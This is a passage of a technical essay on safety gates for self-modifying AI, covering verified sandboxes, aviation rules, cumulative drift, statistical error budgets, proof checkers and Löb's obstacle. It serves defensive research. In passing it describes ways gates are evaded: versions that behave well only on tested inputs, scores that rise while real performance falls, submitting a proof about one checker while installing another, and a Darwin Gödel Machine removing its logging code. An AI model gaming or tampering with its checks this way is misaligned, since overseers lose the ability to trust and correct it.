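For many kinds of software, a verified sandbox is easier to build than a verified fallback. The xv6 proof includes a sandbox where a user can run an unverified program, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem guarantees that the kernel will still work correctly. The program can change files only through access it inherits when it starts, but it can print anything on the screen until the machine restarts. A sandboxed agent could likewise mislead the person reading its output.

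### Refusing the change

Refusing the change requires no further analysis and keeps in place the version that people have already checked. It also loses whatever the change would have achieved. That loss can be serious if the change repairs a security flaw, because the old version remains open to attack. A gate therefore needs some way for people to examine urgent repairs that it cannot prove safe.

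Aviation regulators' guidance has so far mostly excluded systems that learn in service. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning that covers only models that are fixed at approval. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, which build on its earlier guidance. Drafts of ED-324/ARP6983, a standard that the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International began developing in 2019, also concentrate on models that finish learning before they enter service. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety treats safety assurance differently for "learned" systems, which no longer change, and "learning" systems, which do.

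These limits are consistent with the rule that manufacturers must test the finished program even if they also supply proofs. If a network's weights change during a flight, the earlier tests covered a version that is no longer running. The experimental F-15 could fly with changing weights because it was a research aircraft with a test pilot, a restricted range of flight conditions and conventional controls to fall back on.

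Manufacturers can still improve a model after it enters service by collecting flight data, training a new version on the ground and submitting it for approval as a design change. Under the same rule, an AI system could train any number of modified copies of itself, but the version in use would stay fixed until a replacement passed the gate.

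## Keeping a guarantee over many changes

A gate may have to judge thousands of self-modifications one after another, and a rule that is safe for one change is not necessarily safe for a thousand. Gates can follow three different rules:

- Prove the property afresh for each new version, regardless of how that version came about.
- Prove that each change preserves the property, so that the new version has it if the old one did.
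- Accept a change on evidence that leaves a small chance of error.

Either kind of proof can protect an unlimited series of changes, as long as the property and the checker stay the same. If the gate proves the property afresh for every version, no version runs without its own proof. If the gate proves that each change preserves the property, the argument is the same as for a loop invariant. The original version has the property and each change preserves it, so every later version has it too.

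Fresh proofs usually take longer because the analyser has to go through the whole program again, but they don't inherit mistakes. Suppose a faulty version passed because of a bug in the checker. After the bug was fixed, a fresh proof of the next version would fail if the fault was still there, but a proof that the next version behaves like the faulty one could still succeed.

### Small changes that add up

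A limit that holds for each version may not hold for the whole series. The purchasing agent described earlier can spend at most 500 dollars, and the proof starts from `total = 0`. If every new version resets `total` to 0, ten versions can together spend 5,000 dollars, even though the gate proved the limit for each one. Each new version must instead start from the previous version's total, and its proof must hold for any starting total from 0 to 500.

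Two changes can each be proven safe against the same version and still break a guarantee when combined. Suppose a program checks the spending limit twice before it pays. Either check alone enforces the limit, so a gate could approve one patch that removes the first check and another that removes the second. Applying both would leave no check. The gate must therefore examine the second patch again, against a version that already contains the first.

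Requirements that compare each version only with its predecessor permit a slow decline. If each version may use 10% more memory than the last, 50 changes can multiply memory use by 117. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study in which Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon examined this problem in medical prediction software and called it "bio-creep". If each new version may be one percentage point less accurate than the last, 20 approvals can lower accuracy from 95% to 75%. Comparing every version with one fixed standard prevents this.

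Distances between sets of weights add up in the same way. Suppose a gate has certified a ball of radius 0.05 around some safe weights, and each update moves the weights by 0.01. Five updates in the same direction reach the edge of the ball, where the guarantee ends. Random updates would partly cancel and typically take about 25 steps to reach the edge, but training updates are not random. A gate that checks only the length of each update would not detect this drift, so it has to measure the distance from the certified centre.

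Re-centring the ball on the new weights doesn't by itself extend the guarantee. If the weights have moved 0.03 from the centre of a ball of radius 0.05, the original proof guarantees only the remaining two-fifths of the safety margin, so the new ball has a radius of 0.02 and lies entirely inside the old one. Going further requires measuring the margin again at the new weights and finding that it is larger than the guaranteed minimum. For language models, the margin would have to be measured again often. By Scrivens's formula for transformers, the ball has room for 11.6 training steps in a toy model but only 2.3 in one with the dimensions of a 7-billion-parameter model.

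Small chances of error add up too. If a gate makes a wrong decision 0.1% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. In 5,000 decisions, it is more than 99%. If the errors come in clusters, the chance of at least one is lower, but the average number in 1,000 decisions is still one.

### Comparing two versions of a program

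Most patches alter a small part of a program, so a proof about the difference can be much simpler than a proof about the whole. Delmas and Miné (2019), in *Analysis of Software Patches Using Numerical Abstract Interpretation*, describe an analysis that tries to prove that two versions give equal outputs whenever they receive equal inputs. Their work is a collaboration between Airbus and Sorbonne University. One of their examples, slightly rewritten, has these two versions:

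```
# old version              # new version
c = 1                      c = 0
for i in range(a):         for i in range(a):
    c = c + b                  c = c + b
r = c                      r = c + 1
```

Both versions compute a × b + 1. An analyser that examined each version separately would need the invariant c = b × i + 1 to prove this. That invariant multiplies two variables, so neither intervals nor octagons can express it.

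The researchers instead merge the versions into one "double program", like the paired copies in the earlier check for information leaks, and mark where they differ. The old `c` starts at 1 and the new `c` at 0. Both loops run the same number of times, and each pass adds the same `b` to both, so the old `c` stays larger by 1. The last line of the new version adds the missing 1, which makes the outputs equal. The proof needs only the invariant c<sub>old</sub> = c<sub>new</sub> + 1, which octagons can express. Delmas and Miné also designed a less computationally demanding domain that records only the differences between the two copies.

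The method was applied to a real patch in the GNU code for deleting files. The old code saved an error number in a form that worked only for positive numbers. Two little-used operating systems have negative error numbers, so the patch saved the number in a different field. The analysis proved that the patch changed nothing on systems where the numbers are positive, however many files the program handled.

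The 2019 prototype worked on a toy language and a few small examples. It also compared only runs that finish, so it would miss a patch that made the program hang. A gate that used it would need a separate proof that the new version halts. Delmas's doctoral work, *Static Analysis of Program Portability by Abstract Interpretation* (2022), extended the method to C programs and added a step that lines up the two versions automatically. According to Delmas, Airbus is interested because verification takes about 70% of the effort of producing avionics software under the traditional process.

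Requiring equal outputs is too strict for most improvements, which are meant to change outputs. A gate could still use the method when a proposal is meant only to make the code faster or tidier. It could also require only some outputs to stay the same. For the purchasing agent, it might prove that a patch to the logging code leaves every payment unchanged.

Incremental verifiers save work by keeping the parts of an old proof that a patch doesn't affect. One method gives each function a contract that states what the function requires and what it guarantees. Proofs about code that calls the function rely on this contract rather than on the function's body. When a patch changes only the body, the verifier has to prove that the new body fulfils the contract, but it can keep the proofs for all the callers. If the patch changes the contract, the verifier must check the callers again.

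A verifier can also try the old invariant on the new program. The range [5, 500] is an invariant for the earlier loop `x = 0.9*x + 35`. If a patch changes 35 to 40, one pass takes the range to [44.5, 490], which still lies inside [5, 500], so the old invariant works and the verifier doesn't have to search for another. If the patch changes 35 to 60, the upper bound becomes 510 and the test fails. The new program is still safe, since `x` never passes 600, but the verifier has to find a new invariant.

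### A score that rises while performance falls

A property can hold at every step and still be the wrong one to preserve. Moser and colleagues showed this for gates that run each candidate under a time limit and accept it only if its score rises. Their construction has 2k tasks, and a program solves a task by returning 1. The time limit is T steps per task. Version i of the program is:

```
def version_i(x):          # x is the task, from 0 to 2k - 1
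    if x < i:
        return 1
    if x < 2*k - i:
        wait(T + 1)
        return 1
    return 0
```

The program solves the first i tasks quickly, fails the last i, and solves the rest too slowly for the test to notice. Its score under the time limit is i, while the number of tasks it really solves is 2k − i. Each update makes one more task fast and breaks another. For k = 3, the versions compare as follows:

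| Version | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Failed | Score with time limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In general, the score with the time limit rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. The gate measures the time-limited score correctly, and nothing in the program refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it. A stricter gate that also required every previously passed task to pass again would approve the same updates, because the tasks that break had never passed within the limit.

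If users give up after T steps, nothing of value has been lost and the score with the time limit is the right one. If they would have waited, the gate needs a longer test. A limit long enough to include the slow answers would catch the first update, because the score would drop from 6 to 5. Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit for routine decisions and repeating the evaluation with a larger one from time to time. The longer evaluation should compare the current version with one from several rounds back, so the system's owners must keep old versions. It is an open question how fast performance could drift if the proposer learned when the longer tests took place.

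### A fixed budget for errors

Some properties, such as average accuracy on new data, are much easier to test than to prove. A gate can limit the total risk over an endless series of tests by making each test stricter than the last. Wu and colleagues use this approach to test whether a change is an improvement. For each attempt, the system freezes the candidate, then compares it with the current version on newly drawn test cases. The gate accepts the candidate only if a statistical test rules out "no improvement" at an error rate fixed beforehand.

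For attempt number k, that error rate can be

α<sub>k</sub> = δ / (k(k + 1)),

where δ is the total budget. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the terms cancel when added together and the rates sum to exactly δ. The chance that at least one of several errors occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. So with δ = 5%, the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%, however many attempts there are. The attempts need not be independent, and the proposer may learn from earlier results, provided each candidate is fixed before the gate draws the new test cases. Failed attempts use up part of the budget too.

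With a 5% budget, the permitted error rate falls from 2.5% at the first attempt to 0.045% at the tenth and 0.000005% at the thousandth. The evidence needed grows much more slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the error rate. If a candidate is better by one percentage point and the gate should have a 90% chance of accepting it, a formula that Wu and colleagues give for one simple test requires about 236,000 comparisons at the first attempt and about 631,000 at the thousandth.

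In a demonstration on an image classifier, the gate passed the first proposal, which was further training at a lower learning rate. Accuracy on a separate set of images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second proposal looked 0.43 percentage points better during development but was 0.02 points worse over 25,000 new draws, so the gate kept the existing version.

Simulations supported the budget less clearly. In one, a system adjusted a numerical calculation over 40 rounds. When it adopted any change that looked better on eight test cases, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the error budget, none of 2,000 runs did, but the system needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary test that allowed a 5% error rate at every attempt also made no errors, with slightly fewer evaluations than the budget. In other simulations, the budget reduced the share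 of runs with an error from almost 4% to 0.2% or less. However, nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that had no effect, and it also accepted fewer real improvements.

Wu and colleagues also prove that a gate of this kind will, with probability 1, accept only finitely many changes if there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence from any one attempt can favour a candidate. A fixed number of yes-or-no comparisons per attempt imposes such a limit. The theorem doesn't give a useful estimate of when the gate will stop accepting changes, but it shows that a gate with ever-stricter tests must also allow for collecting more evidence.

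### Limiting what the system can become

Drawing new test cases for every attempt takes a lot of resources, but reusing the old ones is risky because a system may improve its score by fitting their peculiarities. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) conclude that whether reuse is safe depends on the capacity of the whole set of systems it could turn itself into.

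They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which a family of predictors can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. Predictors that answer "yes" wherever a polynomial of degree d is positive can match any labels, even random ones, on d + 1 different points, so their VC dimension is d + 1. A perfect score on d + 1 examples is therefore no evidence of how such a predictor will do on new ones. If an agent can raise the degree without limit and does so whenever that improves its score, its capacity grows without end.

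Wang and colleagues consider the family of all predictors that the agent's modifications could ever reach. They prove that learning is guaranteed for every possible source of data if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. The polynomials show that the family's VC dimension can be infinite even when each version's is finite. In that case, an agent may still learn well from the data it meets, but no sample size is large enough for every possible source.

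Their Two-Gate rule accepts a change only if it meets two conditions:

- The new predictor belongs to a family that somebody fixed before looking at the validation data, and this family's VC dimension is at most K.
- The new predictor's error rate on the validation data is lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ.

Here ε bounds how far the measured error rate can be from the true one, for every predictor in the family at once. The new predictor may be worse than measured by up to ε, and the old one better by up to ε, which still leaves a true improvement of at least τ. Because the bound covers the whole family, the chance of a mistake doesn't grow with the number of changes, and the gate can use the same validation data for all of them.

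With n validation examples and a failure probability δ, the size of ε is roughly

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / n).

For K = 100, a million examples and δ = 1%, this is about one percentage point, ignoring a constant factor. That is practical for a small classifier. But a large network's VC dimension can be at least its number of weights, and with K = 1 billion the same accuracy would take about ten trillion examples. The rule also limits the number of improvements. If the error rate starts at 20%, the best predictor in the family has 5%, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 15 changes.

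### Why some classifier gates run out of improvements

Scrivens goes further on gates that tolerate errors, concluding that safety gates for self-improving systems should rely on verification rather than classification. A classifier gate reduces each proposal to a few measured features and accepts it if they look safe. In one of Scrivens's results, such a gate can accept at most about 87 improvements over a million steps, while a sound verifier can accept about 500,000.

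The figure of 87 comes from a simple model in which the gate receives one score for each proposal. The scores of unsafe proposals follow a bell curve, and those of safe proposals follow the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation. The gate's error budget is 1, so if all million proposals were unsafe, it could accept at most one on average. The threshold must therefore lie 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. That is 3.75 above the safe average, and only 87 safe proposals in a million score that high.

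The result depends heavily on how informative the score is. With the curves three standard deviations apart, the same calculation gives about 40,000 acceptances. With five, it gives about 597,000, which is more than the verifier accepts. Scrivens reports separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three simulated systems. At those separations, a classifier would accept fewer than two changes, so those features were nearly useless, but others might be more informative.

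The verifier's figure of 500,000 acceptances assumes a gate that accepts half of all safe proposals. Nobody has proved or measured that figure, and the ball gates in Scrivens's demonstrations accepted 29% and 35%. Even 500,000 acceptances may not be 500,000 improvements, because all the accepted weights lie in one small ball until somebody certifies a new centre.

Scrivens argues that the gap exists in principle, because a classifier that never accepts an unsafe proposal must also reject every safe one. The proof assumes that any range of feature values found among safe proposals also occurs among unsafe ones. But the ball gate is itself a yes-or-no rule with a single feature, the distance from the certified centre. The theorem doesn't apply to it because no unsafe weights lie closer than the radius, so the assumption fails at those distances.

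Overlap comes from information the gate lacks. Suppose an update consists of two numbers, `a` and `b`, and is safe if their sum is at most 1. A gate that reads only `a` can never establish that an update is safe, because a large enough `b` would make it unsafe. A gate that reads both can add them and classify every update correctly. Similarly, if each set of a network's weights is definitely safe or definitely unsafe, a gate with access to all the weights has enough information to classify them, although the calculation may be far too hard.

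The gap therefore comes from what the features leave out, not from a general weakness of yes-or-no rules. Scrivens lists perfectly separable features among the cases the results don't cover. Verification can still prove that a region contains no unsafe weights, which random tests cannot do. The bound is also a useful warning about a gate that reads only a short summary of each proposal, because stricter tests don't give it more information.

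### Whether a certificate can survive self-modification

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* contains a theorem that seems to rule out lasting guarantees. It models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns any program's text into that of its next version. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe.

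The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status". It assumes that a program that never returns counts as unsafe and stays unsafe after the modification, and that the modification rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Some programs therefore keep their status and others do not, so the property is non-trivial. The proof also assumes that what the next version computes depends only on what the old version computes, which makes the property semantic.

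The paper also concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after the next change, but this doesn't follow, as its own example shows. In that example, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and the rule produces a version that runs forever on every input except 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The original question was hard only because it required finding out whether the current version was safe, which is already known here.

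A different example rescues the conclusion for some rules. Call a program safe if it returns 0 on input 0, and let the next version return on each input `i` what the old one returned on `i + 1`. Now take any program `m` and input `w`, and write:

```
def current(i):
    if i == 1:
        m(w)
    return 0
```

This version is safe, because `current(0)` returns 0. The next version is safe exactly when `current(1)` returns 0, which happens exactly when `m` halts on `w`. No algorithm can decide that in every case, so knowing that the current version is safe is not always enough to determine whether the next one is.

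Restricting the changes avoids the problem. If a gate permits only kinds of change that provably preserve the property, such as updates inside a certified region of weights, the rule never makes a safe program unsafe. One of the theorem's assumptions then fails, so the theorem doesn't apply. The paper accepts this solution, although it reduces the capacity for self-improvement.

A gate that may return "don't know" can also check the actual new version before it runs. The old version can keep running until the check finishes, so the delay postpones the improvement without exposing anyone to an unchecked program. The paper's objection that an unchecked version may already be acting during the check applies only if the system installs the new version first.

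The paper's last theorem on this subject concerns gates that judge a program by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs. For any such gate that approves flawless behaviour on those inputs, there is a series of versions that pass every time and are unsafe every time. Each one behaves well on the inputs that the gate will try and badly on all others:

```
def version(x):
    if x in tested_inputs:
        return safe_answer
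    return unsafe_answer
```

The paper extends this to every verifier that finishes, on the grounds that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a static analyser follows both branches, so it would find the unsafe answer on the last line and raise an alarm.

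## Changes to the checker itself

Engineers run the analyser Astrée on the ground before a flight-control program flies, and the program cannot change the analyser. An AI system that works on its own software may have good reasons to propose a new checker, because a more precise one would return "don't know" less often. But a faulty checker can do more damage than a faulty patch to one version, because it can approve any number of faulty patches.

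### What the Airbus proofs take on trust

The trusted base of a proof consists of the parts whose failure would make the proof worthless. For Astrée's proofs, it includes the analyser, the compiler and the processor. For a proof that a task meets its time limit, it also includes aiT's model of the processor and its memory. If the real chip were slower than modelled, a task could miss a deadline that aiT had proved it would meet.

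Companies gain some confidence in such tools by qualifying them. Souyris and colleagues explain that DO-178B separates development tools, such as code generators, which can introduce errors into the program, from verification tools, which can at worst fail to reveal them. Airbus qualified aiT, StackAnalyzer and its unit-proof tool, Caveat, as verification tools. Qualification relied on test cases, so a fault could remain in a case nobody tried.

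Airbus considered two ways to deal with compiler bugs. One is a verified compiler such as CompCert, which has a single proof covering every program it compiles. The other is translation validation, which leaves the compiler unverified and proves after each run that the machine code does the same as its source. The compiler can then change freely, because only the validator has to be correct.

In 2015 Jacques-Henri Jourdan and colleagues presented Verasco, a static analyser that they had proved sound in Coq. It checks C programs for run-time errors and supports most of the language, but not recursion or dynamic memory allocation. They connected it to the CompCert compiler so that its results also hold for the compiled program. Users still have to trust Coq's own checker, the formal descriptions of C and the processor, the tools that turn Coq definitions into a running program, and the hardware.

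### A machine that may rewrite its proof searcher

The Gödel machine has no part that must stay fixed. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives it an initial program with two components, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts with axioms that describe:

- how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the initial program, including the proof searcher;
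- whatever the designer knows about the environment;
- the utility function, the quantity that the machine should maximise, such as its expected total reward minus the cost of computation.

The searcher generates programs, each paired with a proof. It looks for a proof that running the paired program now, which would rewrite the machine's software, gives higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is. When it finds one, the machine runs that program. The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic, so it cannot construct an invalid proof.

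If the machine leaves its software as it is, it continues searching for better rewrites. A rewrite that saves an hour today therefore fails the test if it would prevent the machine from finding one tomorrow that saves ten hours. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, relative to its axioms and its initial way of searching.

The rewrite may remove the proof searcher, and *2006* (2007), which summarises the design, explicitly includes this case. Removing it can make sense for a machine that maximises reward, because searching takes time and further improvements may no longer be worth that time. In a safety gate it would be a serious failure, since nothing would check the next change. A designer who wants the checking to continue has to require each proof to show that it will.

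### Löb's theorem

If a new version will itself act on proofs, the old version has to reason about what those proofs guarantee. In logic, a theory is a set of axioms and rules of proof. Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic. Numbers can encode formulas and proofs, so T can express the statement "φ has a proof in T", written □φ.

One might expect T to prove □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true") for every statement φ. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it usually can't:

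If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can therefore prove □φ → φ, the statement that φ is true if T proves it, only when T already proves φ. If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T is consistent, i.e. that it never proves a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, T could prove this only if it also proved 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

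Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Add the axiom "φ is false" to T and call the new theory T′.
2. T′ proves that φ has no proof in T, because such a proof would make φ true.
3. If φ has no proof in T, then T′ is consistent, because deriving a contradiction from "φ is false" would prove φ in T. T′ can carry out this argument, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must then be inconsistent.
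5. So T does derive a contradiction from "φ is false", which means that T proves φ.

### Why an agent cannot vouch for a successor like itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for self-modification in 2013, and called it the Löbian obstacle. Suppose that an agent may do something only if T proves that it is safe. The agent considers handing over to this successor:

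```
def successor(situation):
    for action in options(situation):
        if finds_proof_in_T(action, "is safe"):
            return action
    return do_nothing
```

Assume that doing nothing is always safe. Before the agent can hand over, T must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. This looks easy, because the successor takes an action `a` only after finding a proof that `a` is safe. The agent therefore knows □(`a` is safe). To conclude that `a` is safe, it needs

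□(`a` is safe) → (`a` is safe).

By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions it already proves safe. If T proved it for every action, T would also prove that every action is safe, including deleting all the user's files.

People want a better successor because it will find solutions that the present agent has not found, so the agent cannot be expected to work out in advance everything the successor might do and prove each action safe. A useful result must therefore allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this requirement the Vingean principle, a name taken from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

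The problem arises even if the successor is no more capable than the agent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent cannot even affirm the soundness of its reasoning before the modification. This affects the Gödel machine too, because the value of leaving its software alone depends on the rewrites that later proofs will lead it to make. The machine may still be able to justify replacing a routine with a faster one that gives the same answers, since that argument doesn't depend on whether future proofs are right.

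The obstacle also appears in logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three common assumptions that lead to it: an agent believes the consequences of its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes everything that the logic proves. If the logic also allows sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's theorem follows. Adding the assumption that whatever the agent knows is true then makes the logic inconsistent, because the agent ends up knowing everything, including falsehoods. The paper presents two logics that avoid this by assuming less.

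### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic. T<sub>1</sub> adds the principle that whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves is true, T<sub>2</sub> adds the same principle about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied such sequences. An agent that uses T<sub>2</sub> can approve a successor that uses T<sub>1</sub>, which can approve one that uses T<sub>0</sub>, where the series ends. Starting from T<sub>100</sub> allows 100 replacements, but each new version can prove less than the one before it.

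Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric polymorphism avoids this decline by replacing the fixed number with a variable. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a related technique called model polymorphism. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version `v`, together with the later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Let A(t) be an assumption that becomes stronger as t grows. Before installing `v`, the system requires a proof that

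for every t, A(t) → Safe(t, v).

The system's designers want to show that the original version, v<sub>0</sub>, is safe for t + 1 updates. The first update uses up one of these, so they only need its replacement `v` to be safe for the remaining t. They know that `v` came with a proof, but moving from "this is provable" to "this is true" requires the stronger assumption A(t + 1). The result is

A(t + 1) → Safe(t + 1, v<sub>0</sub>),

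which has the same form as the statement required of `v`. The extra assumption and the extra update cancel, so each version can demand the same kind of proof from the next, and no version needs a weaker theory.

This approach requires a very strong mathematical assumption. For each t, A(t) requires t nested "strongly inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they cannot prove that even one exists. To cover every t at once, Fallenstein and Kumar suggest assuming that a still larger infinity, a Mahlo cardinal, exists. Set theorists study this assumption, but if it turned out to be contradictory, the safety argument would fail.

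*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests a less exotic solution, which is to let the successor think but not act. For example, the successor could search for a proof that an action is safe and pass it to the original agent, which would check the proof and then act. Because the original agent can go through the steps of this particular proof itself, T proves that the action is safe, and the agent doesn't need to believe that every provable statement is true. Proof-carrying code uses the same arrangement. The drawbacks are that every action has to wait for the check and that the old checker stays in charge indefinitely. For self-modification, according to the paper, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite.

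Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bounded version of Löb's theorem that Andrew Critch published in 2019. Let φ[k] be a statement that mentions a number k. Suppose a theory proves, for all k above some threshold, that φ[k] is true if it has a proof of length at most k. Then φ[k] has such a proof for every large enough k.

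The paper applies the theorem to a program that cooperates with another program if it finds a proof, of length at most k, that the other will cooperate. When two copies meet, a proof within that limit that both cooperate would make both cooperate. By the theorem, such a proof exists once k is large enough, so they do cooperate. The same theorem is a problem for a safety gate, because a theory that proved in general that a short proof of "this action is safe" implies that the action is safe would also prove that the action is safe, whether or not it is. The theory can prove this implication for any one fixed length limit, because only finitely many proofs fall within it, but the argument gets longer as the limit rises.

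Other researchers give up proof and use probabilities, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility, and ask when such an agent would see no advantage in modifying itself. In their first result, the agent chooses its whole plan in advance, with a response to every possible observation. If only behaviour affects the outcome, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could plan to behave as the modified version would. They acknowledge that the result is unrealistic, since a capable agent has to work some things out as it goes.

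An agent that chooses each response separately can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and chooses again. It gets 10 dollars for green both times, 5 dollars for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that its other choice is red, then red is worth 3.50 dollars on average and green only 3 dollars. It may therefore choose red both times, and would gain by turning itself into an agent that plans ahead. The second result assumes that such failures don't occur, which the paper calls a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Both results concern only what the agent prefers, so an agent with harmful goals could satisfy both results and keep those goals.

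*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* also replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. This does not solve the earlier problem of small errors adding up over many changes.

### Provers that replace their own checkers

Milawa, a theorem prover by Jared Davis, has replaced its own proof checker. Kookamara's *Milawa* outlines the plan, in which people first examine a simple checker, A, that is short enough for mathematicians to verify in the ordinary way. A then verifies a more powerful checker B, B verifies C, and so on.

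The initial checker accepts only proofs that spell out every step, which makes them extremely long. Later checkers accept larger steps. For example, one can calculate that the factorial of 5 is 120 and accept the result at once, while the original needs a detailed derivation. A command called `switch` installs a new checker. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain that the user must first prove a "fidelity claim" using the checker currently in place:

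If the new checker accepts something as a proof of φ, then φ has a fully detailed proof that the original checker would accept.

Milawa goes through a series of these extensions, up to a "level 11" checker that can apply a sequence of proof methods as a single step. According to Myreen (2019), the file containing the proofs for this process is 4 gigabytes and takes 16 hours to check.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the fidelity claim is only that a detailed proof of φ exists, not that φ is true. The extensions shorten proofs but don't change the logic, so the original checker could, given enough time, prove anything a later checker can.

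The assurance that Milawa's theorems are true comes from a separate prover, HOL4. Davis and Myreen used it to show that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700-line kernel follows that logic, and that the software running the kernel executes it correctly. They wrote this software for the purpose, and it consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code and an unverified 200-line C program that allocates memory. By comparison, the source code of an ordinary system for running such a prover takes up 15 to 50 megabytes. The remaining trusted base includes HOL4, the model of the processor's instructions, the C program and the hardware.

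Milawa also has to ensure that the checker it runs is the one the proof is about, because the fidelity claim concerns a mathematical function, while the computer executes a program. Milawa therefore creates the function and the program together, from the same definition, and does not let users redefine the kernel's functions. A gate for self-modifications would need a similar link between the proof and the installed checker, or an AI system could submit a proof about one checker and install another.

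Fallenstein and Kumar worked on the step from "φ is provable" to "φ is true", which Milawa leaves to an outside prover. They used HOL4 to reason about a formal copy of its own logic, called inner HOL. Their roughly 1,800 lines of code, supported by 1,000 lines of proof script, automatically prove that a statement means the same in the copy as in the original. Assuming one strongly inaccessible cardinal, HOL4 can then prove that a statement is true if it is provable in inner HOL. Proofs in inner HOL cannot use that assumption, so this result doesn't cover proofs that rely on it. Repeated self-replacement therefore needs the series of assumptions A(t).

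This work produced tools for reasoning about self-replacement, but not a system that replaces itself. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Fallenstein worked, says that the implementation ran into difficulties that earlier theory had not made obvious. The next goal was to build toy agents that reason this way. Fallenstein and Kumar also proposed a version of HOL that, like Milawa, could replace its own checker. Milawa lets a new checker accept only what the old one could prove. Their version would require only that whatever the new checker accepts is true, so the new checker could use a stronger logic.

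### How far the obstacle reaches a practical gate

A gate modelled on Astrée checks what the successor's code can do, so it doesn't rely on the successor's reasoning. For example, the proof for the purchasing agent holds whatever the language model returns, even if the model's arguments are invalid. People can prove the gate's soundness once, from outside, as they did for Verasco, so the gate doesn't have to prove it itself.

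In a simple version of Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system, each update must come with a proof that it is safe. The update must also either leave the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged or remove that mechanism. The designers then have to establish just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that valid proofs have true conclusions.

Comparing the checker's text with the approved version would not detect an agent that redirected calls to a different program or altered the compiler. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed its logging code tampered with its own evaluation in a similar way. The checker and everything it runs on should therefore be kept where the agent has no write permission.

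Löb's theorem blocks fewer changes to the checker than one might expect. The table lists some that an AI system might propose.

| Proposed change | What needs proof | Does Löb's theorem get in the way? |
|---|---|---|
| A better program for finding proofs | Nothing, if the old checker still checks every proof | No |
| A new abstract domain for the analyser | The soundness condition for each instruction | No |
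| A faster checker for the same logic | Whatever it accepts has a proof that the old checker would accept | No |
| A checker for a logic at least as strong, judged by truth | Whatever the new logic proves is true | Yes, unless people accept a further assumption |
| A stricter specification | The new specification implies the old one | No |
| A looser specification | No proof from the old specification can justify it | No, but people have to decide |

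New abstract domains avoid the obstacle because their soundness condition concerns program states, not what a theory can prove. A fixed checker could confirm this condition for a domain written by an AI system, much as the solver did for Gu and colleagues' analysers of neural networks. A system could therefore make its analyser considerably more precise without changing the checker that approves each addition.

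A new proof checker needs more caution even if it uses the same logic. If the old checker has a bug like those in the Linux proof checker described earlier, it might approve an unsound replacement, and every later approval would then be suspect. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the original checker and having it recheck a sample of the new one's decisions. This requires the new checker to be able to write out the detailed proofs it normally skips.

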